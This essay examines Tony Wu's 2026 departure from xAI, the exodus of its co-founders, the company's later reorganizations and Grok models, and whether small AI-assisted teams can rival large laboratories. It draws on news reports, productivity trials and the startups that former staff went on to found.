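People who kept the stock were about 53% better off by that evening than those who took the cash. For someone with 100,000 xAI shares, the difference was about $4 million. Wu's own holding is not public, and neither is whether he took cash, stock or some of each. SpaceX's table of shareholders covers its directors, leading executives and holders of at least 5% of a class of stock, and Wu does not appear in it.

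The people who took stock could not sell it on the first day, because most existing shareholders had agreed to a lock-up, a period after a listing when they may not sell. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX jumps 19% in debut, but hurdles lie ahead*, they could start selling only later in the summer. Under SpaceX's timetable, the shares become available in batches. For example, 7% of the shares under the ordinary 180-day restriction became available on the 70th day, and up to 28% after third-quarter results. Some holders had agreed to wait until 2027.

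In February the stock was still hard to sell, but the cash offer gave people money they could use, and many employees took it. In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX spent $2.4 billion buying shares from current and former xAI employees as part of the merger. At $75.46 each, that comes to about 32 million xAI shares, or roughly 1% of the company. Because former employees could sell too, people who left did not necessarily lose the chance.

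Even after the merger, Wu may have had shares that he would lose by leaving. Startups usually hand over an employee's shares gradually, a process called vesting, and someone who leaves normally forfeits whatever has not vested. According to SpaceX's filing, unvested xAI awards became SpaceX awards on the same schedule. If Wu's shares vested over four years, as is common at startups, starting when xAI was incorporated in March 2023, a little over a quarter of them were still unvested when he left. He would have given those up four months before a large stock market listing. His real terms may have been quite different, since founders often negotiate their own.

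Money can explain why Wu resigned in February, but not why he wanted to leave. He could have sold shares and kept his job, as current employees did, and four founders had left before the merger gave anyone the chance to sell. But someone who already wanted to leave in January, and knew a deal was coming, would have had a strong financial reason to wait for it.

### Had the work worn people down?

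The Financial Times reported that Ba resigned after tensions in the technical team over demands to improve the performance of xAI's models. Musk was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Ba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked him about the report. This is evidence about Ba and his team, and Reuters did not apply it to Wu. *xAI Co-Founders Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba Join Exodus* (2026), a repost, applied a similar explanation more widely. Its introduction describes half of the co-founders as leaving amid tensions over the merger and the race with rivals. That can't be right for Kosic, who left in mid-2024, or for Yang, who was ill.

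Nolan described similar tensions more generally, over the pace of product development as well as technical demands. She also cited a Financial Times report that Musk was frustrated with xAI's "companions", chatbot characters that people used less than the company expected. There is no sign that Wu worked on them.

The most detailed complaints come from two former employees who left before the reorganization and spoke to Field anonymously. One felt xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase". He said the company worked very fast but never produced a large advance over what its competitors had already released. He also said the leaders disagreed about which features to build and that infighting sometimes stalled the work. The company made many decisions about what to release in a group chat on X that included all its employees and Musk. The other man told Field, "You survive by shutting up and doing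 what Elon wants." He thought xAI took almost no risks on untried ideas and could not beat OpenAI by copying what it had done a year earlier.

These accounts agree with each other and with Kazemi's public complaint about laboratories all building the same thing. They are also believable for xAI's reasoning work, which had started months behind OpenAI's. But two unhappy former employees are a small sample, and a selective one, because people who are content rarely contact reporters. The two men may also have worked far from Wu's teams.

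For Wu himself, the explanation rests on his position. He led reasoning at a company whose owner was unhappy with its model, so any demand for better performance would have affected him about as much as anyone. He may have found this exhausting, though his fond mention of the war rooms and battles suggests that he enjoyed at least some of it. Catching up might have bothered him more than the hours did. He had made his name with new methods such as STaR, and a company that avoids untried ideas has less use for that talent. No source reports that Wu complained about any of this.

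### Did he leave over safety?

Field's two sources criticized xAI's approach to safety more harshly than anything else. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," the first told her. He said many people at the company were disillusioned with its sexual content and its disregard for safety. He also said xAI had let its safety team go, leaving little review of the models beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. The second source said engineers put changes straight into the public product and that for a long time nobody reviewed them. He also claimed Musk was actively trying to make the model "more unhinged" because Musk regarded safety as a kind of censorship.

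Both men were anonymous and had left the company, so they may have exaggerated somewhat, especially in claiming that there was no safety work at all. But there is reason to take them seriously, because they told Field much the same thing, she found no safety team on the organization chart that Musk published, and the scandal over Grok's sexual images of real people was recent. Safety concerns quite likely drove some of the staff to leave.

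Nothing ties Wu to these concerns. He did not raise them in his post, no former colleague has attributed them to him, and his work before and during xAI was on making models reason better. Ba has a closer connection because he led safety as well as research, so if xAI did dismantle its safety team, it did so in his area. That could have been a reason for him to leave, or he could have agreed with the decision or made it himself. Ba did not mention safety as a reason either, and he offered to remain a friend of the team, which people who resign in protest rarely do.

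### What the timing suggests

Wu and Ba left less than a day apart. From Kosic in mid-2024 to Yang in January 2026, xAI lost a founder about once every five months. At that rate, the chance that another would leave within a day of Wu by coincidence is less than 1%, so the two resignations were probably connected. The merger, the reorganization and the pressure over Grok are all possible causes. The two men, who were old collaborators, may also simply have talked to each other.

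Ba left the day after Wu, which counts against the idea that Wu left only because he had a new project. He may well have had one, but it would not explain Ba's exit. The merger, the exits and the reorganization all fell within ten days, so the dates fit each of the other explanations, which makes it difficult to choose among them.

The transfer of Wu's teams to Zhang is the most useful evidence, because it is specific to Wu and came before he resigned. Together with the merger, it supports a fairly ordinary explanation in which Musk had reduced Wu's job, the sale to SpaceX gave Wu a good moment to leave, and he liked the idea of working in a small team again. The reduction probably mattered most, but the evidence for this is thin. Business Insider's report does not explain why Zhang took over the teams, and Wu might have asked for the change because he already intended to leave.

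## What happened to xAI and its reasoning work after Wu left

Two days after Wu resigned, Musk gave xAI a new structure with no separate group for reasoning. Three of the four people he put in charge were co-founders, and all three had left by the end of March.

### Who took over reasoning

Babu and Hu of Reuters listed the four teams that Musk presented at the 11 February staff meeting. Aman Madaan was to lead the team for Grok's main model and voice features, and Manuel Kroiss the team for coding models and machine learning infrastructure. Guodong Zhang would lead Imagine, which makes images and video, and Toby Pohlen would lead Macrohard, a project to have AI agents do a company's work. Longport reported that Zhang had a larger role, which included part of the coding team and authority over the people running X.

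Musk told xAI's staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Coding was a priority, and he expected Grok's coding model to be "state of the art" within two to three months. In January, Grok's website had about 3.4% of the traffic to AI chatbots, compared with 64.5% for ChatGPT and 21.5% for Google's Gemini.

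Madaan presumably took over reasoning, since Grok's main model was a reasoning model. Zhang may have kept some of it, because he had taken over post-training and some of Wu's teams shortly before Wu resigned. Babu and Hu did not name anyone as head of reasoning.

In April, Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had become xAI's president, sent staff a memo reorganizing the company again. According to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, Aditya Gupta would head post-training and reinforcement learning, making him the closest to a successor to Wu. Beibin Li, who had worked at Microsoft and Meta, would lead post-training for Grok's coding model. Devendra Chaplot, who had joined in March, would lead pre-training, and Madaan would move to the tools and data pipelines that the other teams use.

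This gave pre-training and reinforcement learning separate heads again. Zhang can't have run both for much more than two months, so the arrangement looks less like a considered plan for dividing the chips, though almost nothing in xAI's structure lasted long that spring.

### Seven founders in seven weeks

Wu was the first of seven co-founders who left within 46 days. Only four had left before him, starting with Kyle Kosic. *One of the original employees at Elon Musk's xAI has left* (Mathews, 2024) dates Kosic's exit to April 2024, slightly earlier than the "mid-2024" given in later reports.

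Pohlen announced his exit on 26 February. He seemed to want time to rest and think about what to do next, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's xAI Loses Half Its Founders As Toby Pohlen Steps Down* (2026). Zhang left on 12 March after taking the blame for problems with the coding product, according to a Financial Times report cited in eWeek's *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures*. Kroiss told people in March that he was leaving, and Ross Nordeen left on Friday 27 March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Nordeen had reported directly to Musk, and The Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years* noted that the xAI badge had disappeared from his X profile.

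| Co-founder | Left | Role at xAI | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | April 2024 | Infrastructure | Returned to OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Researcher | – |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Chief engineer | To start a venture capital firm that backs AI safety research and startups |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Researcher | Lyme disease; became an informal adviser |
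| Tony Wu | 9 February 2026 | Reasoning | None given |
| Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 | Research and safety | To "recalibrate"; reported tensions over model performance |
| Toby Pohlen | 26 February 2026 | Macrohard | Rest and reflection |
| Zihang Dai | March 2026 | Researcher | – |
| Guodong Zhang | 12 March 2026 | Imagine; part of coding | Reportedly blamed for the coding product |
| Manuel Kroiss | March 2026 | Coding and infrastructure; later pre-training | – |
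| Ross Nordeen | 27 March 2026 | Musk's "right-hand operator" | – |

Musk's remark in February that some people suit a company's early stages better than its later ones is a poor explanation for the last few exits. He made it at the same meeting where he gave Pohlen, Kroiss and Zhang three of the four main jobs, so he evidently thought then that they suited the later stage too.

The Next Web argued that xAI's problems must be organisational, because every founder left even though the company had SpaceX's money and equipment. That is probably right but incomplete, because people also had financial reasons to leave. The merger had just given them a way to sell shares, and Meta was reportedly offering top researchers packages worth up to $300 million over four years.

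### Rebuilding from the foundations

On 12 March, the day Zhang left, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". He also told a conference that week that "Grok is currently behind in coding", according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*. A month earlier, he had predicted that the coding model would soon be state of the art.

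The Next Web read Musk's "not built right" post as a vindication of the people who had left. It could equally be a criticism of them, since they had built the company, under his own supervision from the start.

Executives from Tesla and SpaceX came in to audit the teams and identify weak performers. Insiders told reporters that morale was poor and blamed burnout and Musk's management. xAI cut parts of the Imagine and Macrohard teams, and later several recruiters. Meanwhile, Musk reviewed old job applications for good candidates the company had turned away. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that he apologised to them on X. xAI also hired two engineers, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool.

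Macrohard was the most visibly affected project. Two of its leaders left in February and Pohlen lasted 16 days, according to a summary of Business Insider's *XAI's Macrohard project stalls as Tesla ramps up a similar AI agent*. Nearly two dozen engineers left the project or moved to other teams. By mid-March xAI had reportedly paused it, and Musk sent Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, to restart it. Tesla was meanwhile developing a similar agent called Digital Optimus.

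In his April memo, Nicolls was as blunt as Musk, calling xAI "clearly behind" its competitors and the training performance of its computing systems "embarrassingly low". He presumably meant that the chips were doing much less useful work than they could. In reinforcement learning, that would have meant the model made fewer attempts at each problem.

xAI also lost many employees who were not founders. Its pre-training team shrank to fewer than five people and four leaders of Grok's coding work left within months, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which summarises reporting by The Information. One employee also accidentally deleted important training data, which set the company back two to three weeks. TokenFeed's *SpaceXAI is bleeding talent as fast as it merges companies*, a short news digest, reports that more than 50 researchers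 and engineers left after February. At least eleven went to Meta and at least seven to Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

*SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026), an organisation chart that The Information updated on 7 May, lists Nicolls as in charge and Musk as the only founder left. The chief financial officer, Anthony Armstrong, left in April.

### Renting out the chips

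xAI had more computing power than its shrunken teams seemed able to use well, and in May it began to rent some out to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The price is $1.25 billion a month, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, and the contract runs until May 2029. That comes to $15 billion a year, nearly five times what the AI segment took in during 2025 and slightly more than the $14 billion or so of outside money it needed that year.

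DoNews put the shared capacity at over 220,000 GPUs, more than the cluster on which Wu's team trained Grok 4. xAI had grown a lot since then, and at the February meeting its executives claimed to have a training cluster equivalent to a million Nvidia H100 chips. The lease therefore didn't necessarily leave Grok short of computing power, but a competitor was now paying for chips that xAI could otherwise have used for its own models. The Decoder reported that Google was also renting capacity and that the arrangement was supposedly temporary.

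### The stock market listing and the impairment letter

SpaceX went public on 12 June and raised $75 billion. It had presented itself to investors largely as an AI company. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026), the prospectus put SpaceX's total potential market at $28.5 trillion and attributed 93% of that to AI. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. AI also accounted for 76% of SpaceX's capital spending in the first quarter and, according to Reuters' *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*, caused most of its losses.

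The people who had built the AI business had left by then, but the prospectus didn't mention it. On 16 June SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds affiliated with trade unions, complained about this to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) describes the letter. SOC pointed to the section on "subsequent events", where a company reports important events after the period its accounts cover. SpaceX had included the merger there, but not the departures that followed or Musk's post about rebuilding xAI.

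SOC then asked why the filing did not discuss testing xAI's assets for impairment. Companies run this test when there are signs that part of the business may be worth less than the accounts show. If a division is recorded at $30 billion and the company now estimates its value at $25 billion, it must report the $5 billion difference as a loss. The question was reasonable, because American accounting rules list changes in key personnel among the events that can call for a test of goodwill (the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of identifiable assets).

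A test might well have found nothing to write down, though. A company that buys another with the same controlling owner generally keeps the old book values, so SpaceX should never have recorded the $250 billion price of xAI as an asset. The balance sheet would include xAI's data centers but not its founders, and the data centers were worth enough for Anthropic to rent them.

SOC's complaint about disclosure is stronger. SpaceX warned investors only in general terms about "changes in personnel" and restructurings, when it could have told them that all eleven of xAI's other founders had left. A prospectus should contain what investors need to know, even if anyone who followed the news knew it already. SpaceX had time to include the departures, since it sent the SEC its first draft on 30 March, three days after Nordeen left, and filed the amended version in June. SOC was not a neutral observer,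 since it owned no SpaceX shares and had already warned investors against buying them, but that doesn't affect whether SpaceX left the information out.

The SEC examined the prospectus closely. *Post Mortem*, thedig's review of the SEC's letters to SpaceX, found that SEC staff repeatedly asked why the company left out figures such as monthly users. The letters also covered the AI segment and the Anthropic contract. Separately, Tesla shareholders were suing Musk over the $2 billion that Tesla put into xAI in January, less than two months before he said xAI needed rebuilding.

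### Buying Cursor and changing names

Musk tried to fix xAI's weakness in coding mainly by buying Cursor, a company that was good at it. In April, SpaceX and Cursor agreed that SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their joint work. Four days after the listing, SpaceX chose to buy, and it completed the purchase on 14 August, paying in its own shares. The price was about double the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor the previous November.

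Cursor brought xAI an established product and engineers who knew what programmers want. It also made xAI dependent on competitors, because Cursor's customers use it with models from several laboratories. In August OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, citing contract violations by Musk's companies. OpenAI dropped the restriction on 2 December.

The company changed its name twice in the same period. Musk announced in May that xAI would no longer be a separate company, and in July it became SpaceXAI. In October President Trump instructed federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Musk liked the phrase, and the company became SpaceX Super Intelligence within days.

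### Grok in 2026

xAI went from November to July without a new flagship in general release, if one leaves out Grok 4.20, which was still in beta in March. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July. It was the first model that xAI had trained with Cursor, as Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported. TechNews' *SpaceXAI 發表 Grok 4.5 新模型，token 效率達同級模型二倍* (2026) says that the training data covered coding, science, mathematics and engineering, and that the model was twice as token-efficient as others of its class.

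The easiest place to save tokens is the chain of thought, and xAI had already done so under Wu with Grok 4 Fast. Grok 4.5 was priced far below what Anthropic and OpenAI charged, according to *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026). Efficiency may also help explain the low price, but a company with plenty of chips and few customers has reason to charge little anyway.

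Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. Ramesh (2026) wrote in *SpaceXAI debuts Grok 4.6 model to challenge rival frontier systems* that it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max at a significantly lower cost to businesses. If so, xAI had come close to one of its main competitors six months after losing its head of reasoning. The row over Grok 3's 64 attempts is a reason to be careful with launch comparisons. The leading laboratories have also released stronger models since August, so even a true tie would be weak evidence of where Grok stands in December.

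Musk was less positive. Later in August, The Information published an account of his first address to Cursor's staff with the words "Grok Is Falling Behind" in the headline. He had reason to stress the problem, since he had just paid $60 billion for Cursor's help in solving it. Still, chief executives seldom exaggerate the weakness of their own products, and this was at least the second time that year he had conceded that Grok trailed. Nicolls had written the same in his memo. Their remarks are better evidence than a favourable launch report, though they don't show how far behind Grok was, or whether it was weak in reasoning generally or mostly in coding.

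### What did losing Wu cost?

Grok was behind in March, April and apparently August, all after Wu left, but this can't show how much his exit mattered.

Musk was already dissatisfied with Grok before Wu left, as The Information had reported. Grok's weakness may have helped cause Wu's exit, and if so, not all of it resulted from his leaving.

"Behind" is also a relative measure. Suppose Grok scores 50% on a test in January and the best competing model scores 60%, and by August they score 70% and 85%. Grok has improved by 20 points but fallen further behind. A change in the gap depends as much on progress at OpenAI and Anthropic as on progress at xAI.

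Too many other things changed at about the same time:

| Change | When | Likely effect on Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cut off xAI's official access to Claude | January | Worse coding |
| Zhang took over post-training and some of Wu's teams | Shortly before Wu left | Unclear |
| Six more founders and dozens of other staff left | From February | Worse |
| xAI reorganized repeatedly | February to May | Worse, at least at first |
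| Spending on data centers rose, and xAI rented out chips | First half of 2026 | Mixed |
| Cursor's engineers joined, and the two companies trained a model together | From March | Better |

The Decoder reported that xAI had trained its coding model directly on Claude's outputs for months. After Anthropic revoked access in January, xAI's engineers continued to use Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary service. If Grok's coding relied on Claude's outputs, losing some of them could have hurt the model while Wu and the others were leaving, and an outsider who saw only the dates would blame the departures.

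Wu's influence on the models also continued after 9 February. A flagship model takes months to make, so Grok 4.20, which was in beta by March, must contain a good deal of work done while he was there. Grok 4.5 could have used the problem sets, checkers and training software that his teams left behind. His contribution would fade gradually as others replaced these things, so the models can't be divided cleanly into those made before and after his departure. There is also no way to observe how xAI would have done if Wu had stayed and everything else had happened as it did.

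The combined effect of the departures is easier to judge than the effect of Wu's alone. They almost certainly set Grok back, because a pre-training team of fewer than five people can't do what a large one does, and a company that replaces most of its technical leaders in two months loses time while the new ones learn the systems. Wu's departure probably had a modest effect, at least over the first six months, because the basic method was public knowledge and xAI released two more reasoning models without him. It may matter more over several years if he would have developed another method as important as STaR at xAI, but former employees say the company had little interest in untried ideas in early 2026.

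xAI could find out a little more than outsiders can. It could take one pre-trained model, train it once with the recipe that Wu's teams left and once with Gupta's, and compare the two. Even that would only measure the recipes, since nobody knows how Wu would have changed his own by August.

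## Can a small team armed with AIs "move mountains"?

Wu's farewell line is too vague to test. He didn't say how small the team would be, whose AIs it would use or what would count as moving mountains. He could have meant that a few people with AI can build a valuable product, make a scientific discovery, or train a model to rival those of the largest laboratories. The last is roughly what xAI's twelve founders set out to do in 2023.

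Ten people with AI will almost certainly get more done than the same ten without it. But if AI triples everyone's output, the ten still have to compete with a thousand people who have gained just as much from it. Only an advantage over the thousand would give a researcher a reason to leave a large company for a small one.

### How much AI speeds up skilled work

Randomised trials are the cleanest way to measure what AI adds to one person's work, but the models are usually out of date by the time the results appear. Cui, Demirer and colleagues pooled three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which randomly chosen developers got GitHub Copilot, which at the time mostly suggested the next few lines of code. Those with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced developers gained most.

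METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, got the opposite result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%.

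METR began a second trial that August with newer tools, and published early results in February 2026.

| Trial | Developers | Effect of allowing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies, from 2022 | 4,867 | 26% more tasks completed |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 | 19% more time per task |
| METR, second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more) |

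The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and both include no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. So the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to 2026, but the second trial doesn't give a reliable replacement estimate, and models have improved a great deal since.

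The figures from inside the laboratories are far higher. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, and in May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged. This isn't a controlled comparison, and eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. If a share $f$ of a project is coding, and AI makes that part $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

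$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If coding is 60% of the work and becomes eight times faster, the whole project goes about 2.1 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times faster, because people would still have to choose what to build, wait for experiments and interpret the results. A small team may have an advantage because it spends less time on meetings and approvals, which AI does little to shorten. That is probably the best argument for Wu's version of the idea, though none of these trials tested it.

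### Building a valuable product

Small companies have clearly done this. Maor Shlomo started Base44 on his own, as a tool that builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language. He sold it to the website company Wix in June 2025 for about $80 million, when it was six months old and had eight employees. Lovable, a Swedish company with a similar product, reached $100 million in annualized revenue in July, eight months after launch, with 45 employees. That is about $2.2 million per employee. But annualized revenue is only a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, and a company like this pays a good part of it to its model suppliers.

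It's less clear that AI made the difference. Software has long let a few people serve millions of customers. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, and WhatsApp had 55 when Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for it two years later. Base44 and Lovable also sold AI tools during a boom in AI tools, so some of their success came from what they sold rather than how they built it. To show that AI changed a small team's chances of success, one would need to know how many small teams tried and failed before and after AI tools became available.

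Still, Wu said only that a small team *can* do it, and a few examples are enough to show that. On this reading he was right, though the claim would also have been true in 2012.

### Making a discovery

Mathematics is the obvious place to test this, because Wu cares about it and because of its reported progress in 2026. An analysis that djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in early December counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the years 1992 to 2025 combined.

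Some of the results seem to have needed very few people. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. The problem is whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and proof-checking programs accepted a formal version. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof a day after finding it.

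If the team means only the people who directed the work, these results support Wu's claim very strongly. Mathematicians had failed for decades to solve some of the problems. AlphaGeometry, by comparison, had five authors and solved contest problems whose answers were already known.

But the people who checked the proof of the invariant subspace result are a tiny part of the workforce that made it possible. Anthropic and OpenAI each employ thousands of people and spend billions of dollars on chips. One could answer that every discovery depends on earlier work, and that nobody counts the builders of a telescope as members of the team that finds a planet with it. That comparison is weaker for an internal model, because outsiders can't use it the way astronomers can book time on a shared telescope.

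Outsiders, including small teams, usually get a model of similar strength some months after the company that built it. By then the company may have tried its internal version on every famous problem and solved the most prominent ones. Many others remain, and a specialist in an obscure field may well pick better questions than a company working through a list.

Another difficulty for Wu's claim is that when a model finds the argument and a program checks it, the human team contributes less as the AI improves. In the best results of late 2026, people's part was closer to choosing the problem and making sure the answer was right than to the leading role implied by "a small team armed with AIs." Mathematics is also unusually favorable to his claim because a computer can check a proof. In biology, a team with a brilliant hypothesis still needs a laboratory and months of experiments.

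### Training a rival model

The evidence is mostly against Wu. In his favor, the newer laboratories all began small. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) points out that former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, which was valued at almost $1 trillion by June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). xAI started with twelve people and had a competitive reasoning model in less than two years. But neither company was still small by the time it caught up, and xAI needed 200,000 GPUs to train Grok 4.

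A small team would struggle to afford as much computing power as a large lab uses. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $41 million a day to lease chips, and SpaceX is only one of its suppliers. Safe Superintelligence, the startup of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised more than $1 billion by November 2025, according to Axios. That would cover the SpaceX lease for less than four weeks.

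AI agents don't obviously close this gap, since the large laboratories have them too. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At that rate, if an agent's day were worth a person's, ten researchers would do the work of 41 and a thousand would do the work of 4,100, still a hundred times as much. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Running agents also takes chips, so a team with more money can afford more agents per person.

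A small team could avoid the contest by building something different. On 25 August 2026, two researchers whom recruiters had once approached to lead Project Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's AI startup, presented their own model. According to AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus to model the universe* (2026), their company, Accelerated Understanding, calls it a different type of AI, made for quantities of information that a single computer might not be able to handle. The model may turn out to be important, but it doesn't compete with Claude or GPT, so it isn't evidence that small teams can compete at the frontier.

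### Can they rent or download what they lack?

A small team can use an existing large model instead of training its own from scratch. It can pay for access to the best public models, or download one with open weights, which anyone can run and train further. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. Starting from an open model saves the whole cost of pre-training, which used about half of the computing power that went into training Grok 4. The team would still have to pay for reinforcement learning, but a company that wants a model for one purpose can get by with much less of it than xAI used.

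Several startups now promote this idea. *Don't Be Afraid of Self-Improving AI, Says a16z-Backed Startup Mirendil* (Wright, 2026) contrasts science, in which researchers build on each other's published work, with an AI industry dominated by a few closed laboratories. Mirendil wants to help scientists develop their own AI. Its two founders left Anthropic after barely a year and raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026).

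Renting a model seems good enough for products and for most science. A team that wants to analyze data or build an app seldom needs a model that nobody else has. But the supplier can cut off access to a rented model, as OpenAI threatened to do to Cursor and Anthropic did to xAI, while a team can keep using a model it has downloaded.

The reply is much weaker for training a frontier model, because a supplier has little reason to help a competitor overtake it. A commentator whom Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog complained that Anthropic was using its top model for its own frontier research and had said it would "sabotage" others who tried. This is a critic's description, and Anthropic might describe the policy very differently. The commentator proposed that the leading laboratory stop using its best model for frontier research while everyone else kept access to it. Such a rule would help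 small teams a lot, but it would require the leader to give up its lead voluntarily, which is hard to imagine.

### Ba's forecast, ten months on

Jimmy Ba made a bolder prediction when he left xAI the day after Wu. He wrote that recursive self-improvement loops could "likely go live" within the next twelve months, or by about 10 February 2027, The Decoder reported.

Used loosely, the term means that an AI does some of the work of making the next AI. According to Scientific American, Anthropic uses it more strictly to mean the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human input.

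Ba's claim was loosely right, and arguably it was already true before he posted it. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and some of that code trains the next models. According to eWeek, OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can be given clearly specified research tasks, including ones that would take an experienced researcher a few days. OpenAI had set that goal the previous autumn and met it on schedule.

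He was probably wrong in the strict sense. In its June report on self-improvement, Anthropic stated that people still drove the development of its models. Der Spiegel (2026) quoted the company that summer as writing that such systems had not yet been achieved but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". Anthropic took the possibility seriously enough to want the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher that sets its own questions and runs experiments with less supervision. Its target date is March 2028, thirteen months after Ba's deadline. The system could arrive early, given the pace of the past year, but two months is very little time, and neither company has announced that people are no longer in charge of the work.

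Ba's forecast is hard to reconcile with Wu's optimism about small teams, at least when it comes to building frontier models. If a laboratory's best model speeds up the making of a better one, the leading laboratory will tend to pull further ahead, especially if it also has the most chips. Outsiders would get each model after its owner had used it to build the next. Small teams that only want to use the models could still benefit greatly, since they would be renting stronger ones every few months.

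### What xAI's leavers did

Former xAI staff have started several companies. Each has a small team compared with the labs its founders came from, and most have a lot of money.

#### Epochal

On 24 November 2026, Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss announced Epochal, which aims to teach AI to forecast events. *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Zhang put in $100 million of his own money. Kommersant noted that the figure came from an unnamed source and that Epochal declined to comment on its funding. The team includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but its size isn't public.

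The company's first product, Time Portal, lets an AI agent browse the web as it was at a chosen moment in the past 30 years. Epochal says the archive holds more than a trillion pages. The agent works on a simulated computer whose clock and software match the chosen date, so that it can't tell the date is false.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to check answers, and a forecast can only be checked against what happens later. A model that predicts an election six months away has to wait six months for its reward. Time Portal is meant to avoid that wait. A developer can put the agent in March 2024, ask whether something will happen by September and score the answer at once. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecast of 70% scores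 0.09 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. This extends the idea of rewarding a model for getting 47 + 38 right to questions that have no formula.

Epochal tested Time Portal on 347 live questions from Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Its agents made forecasts at the time, then again through Time Portal some weeks later. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that the replayed web resembles the real one and leaks little of what happened next, since leaks would have moved the second set towards the outcomes.

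A high correlation between the two runs isn't evidence that the forecasts were good, because an agent that is badly overconfident in both would also produce one. The test also leaves out a harder problem, which is that a language model learns about the past in pre-training. A model trained on text from 2025 has already learned who won an election in 2016, however carefully the tool hides the web pages. Either Epochal has to limit itself to questions from after a model's training data ends, or someone has to train models only on older data. Epochal has a 30-year archive and money for training, so it may intend to train such models itself.

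Epochal built the search tool in 90 days, according to *前xAI創始成員成立新創 推「時光入口」助AI模擬歷史預測未來* (林, 2026). That is very quick for an index of this size, and it is probably the closest thing to support for Wu's claim in his former colleagues' work. There is no public information on how much of the work AI agents did, how Epochal gathered the archive, or whether it has licensed the pages. Epochal has shown no sign of revenue yet.

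#### River AI

Igor Babuschkin left xAI to start a venture capital firm and later founded River AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own models*, that River had raised $1.1 billion four months after its incorporation. General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, and AMP PBC led the round. River's stated aim is open-source AI that "anyone can control and shape" for their own needs, according to The Star's *His startup’s goal* (2026).

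If River succeeds, it will strengthen the case for small teams, because its customers would have models that no supplier could withdraw. But River is an unusual small team, since few companies of any size raise a billion dollars in their first half-year. It surely got the money because of its founder's record at DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

#### Humans&

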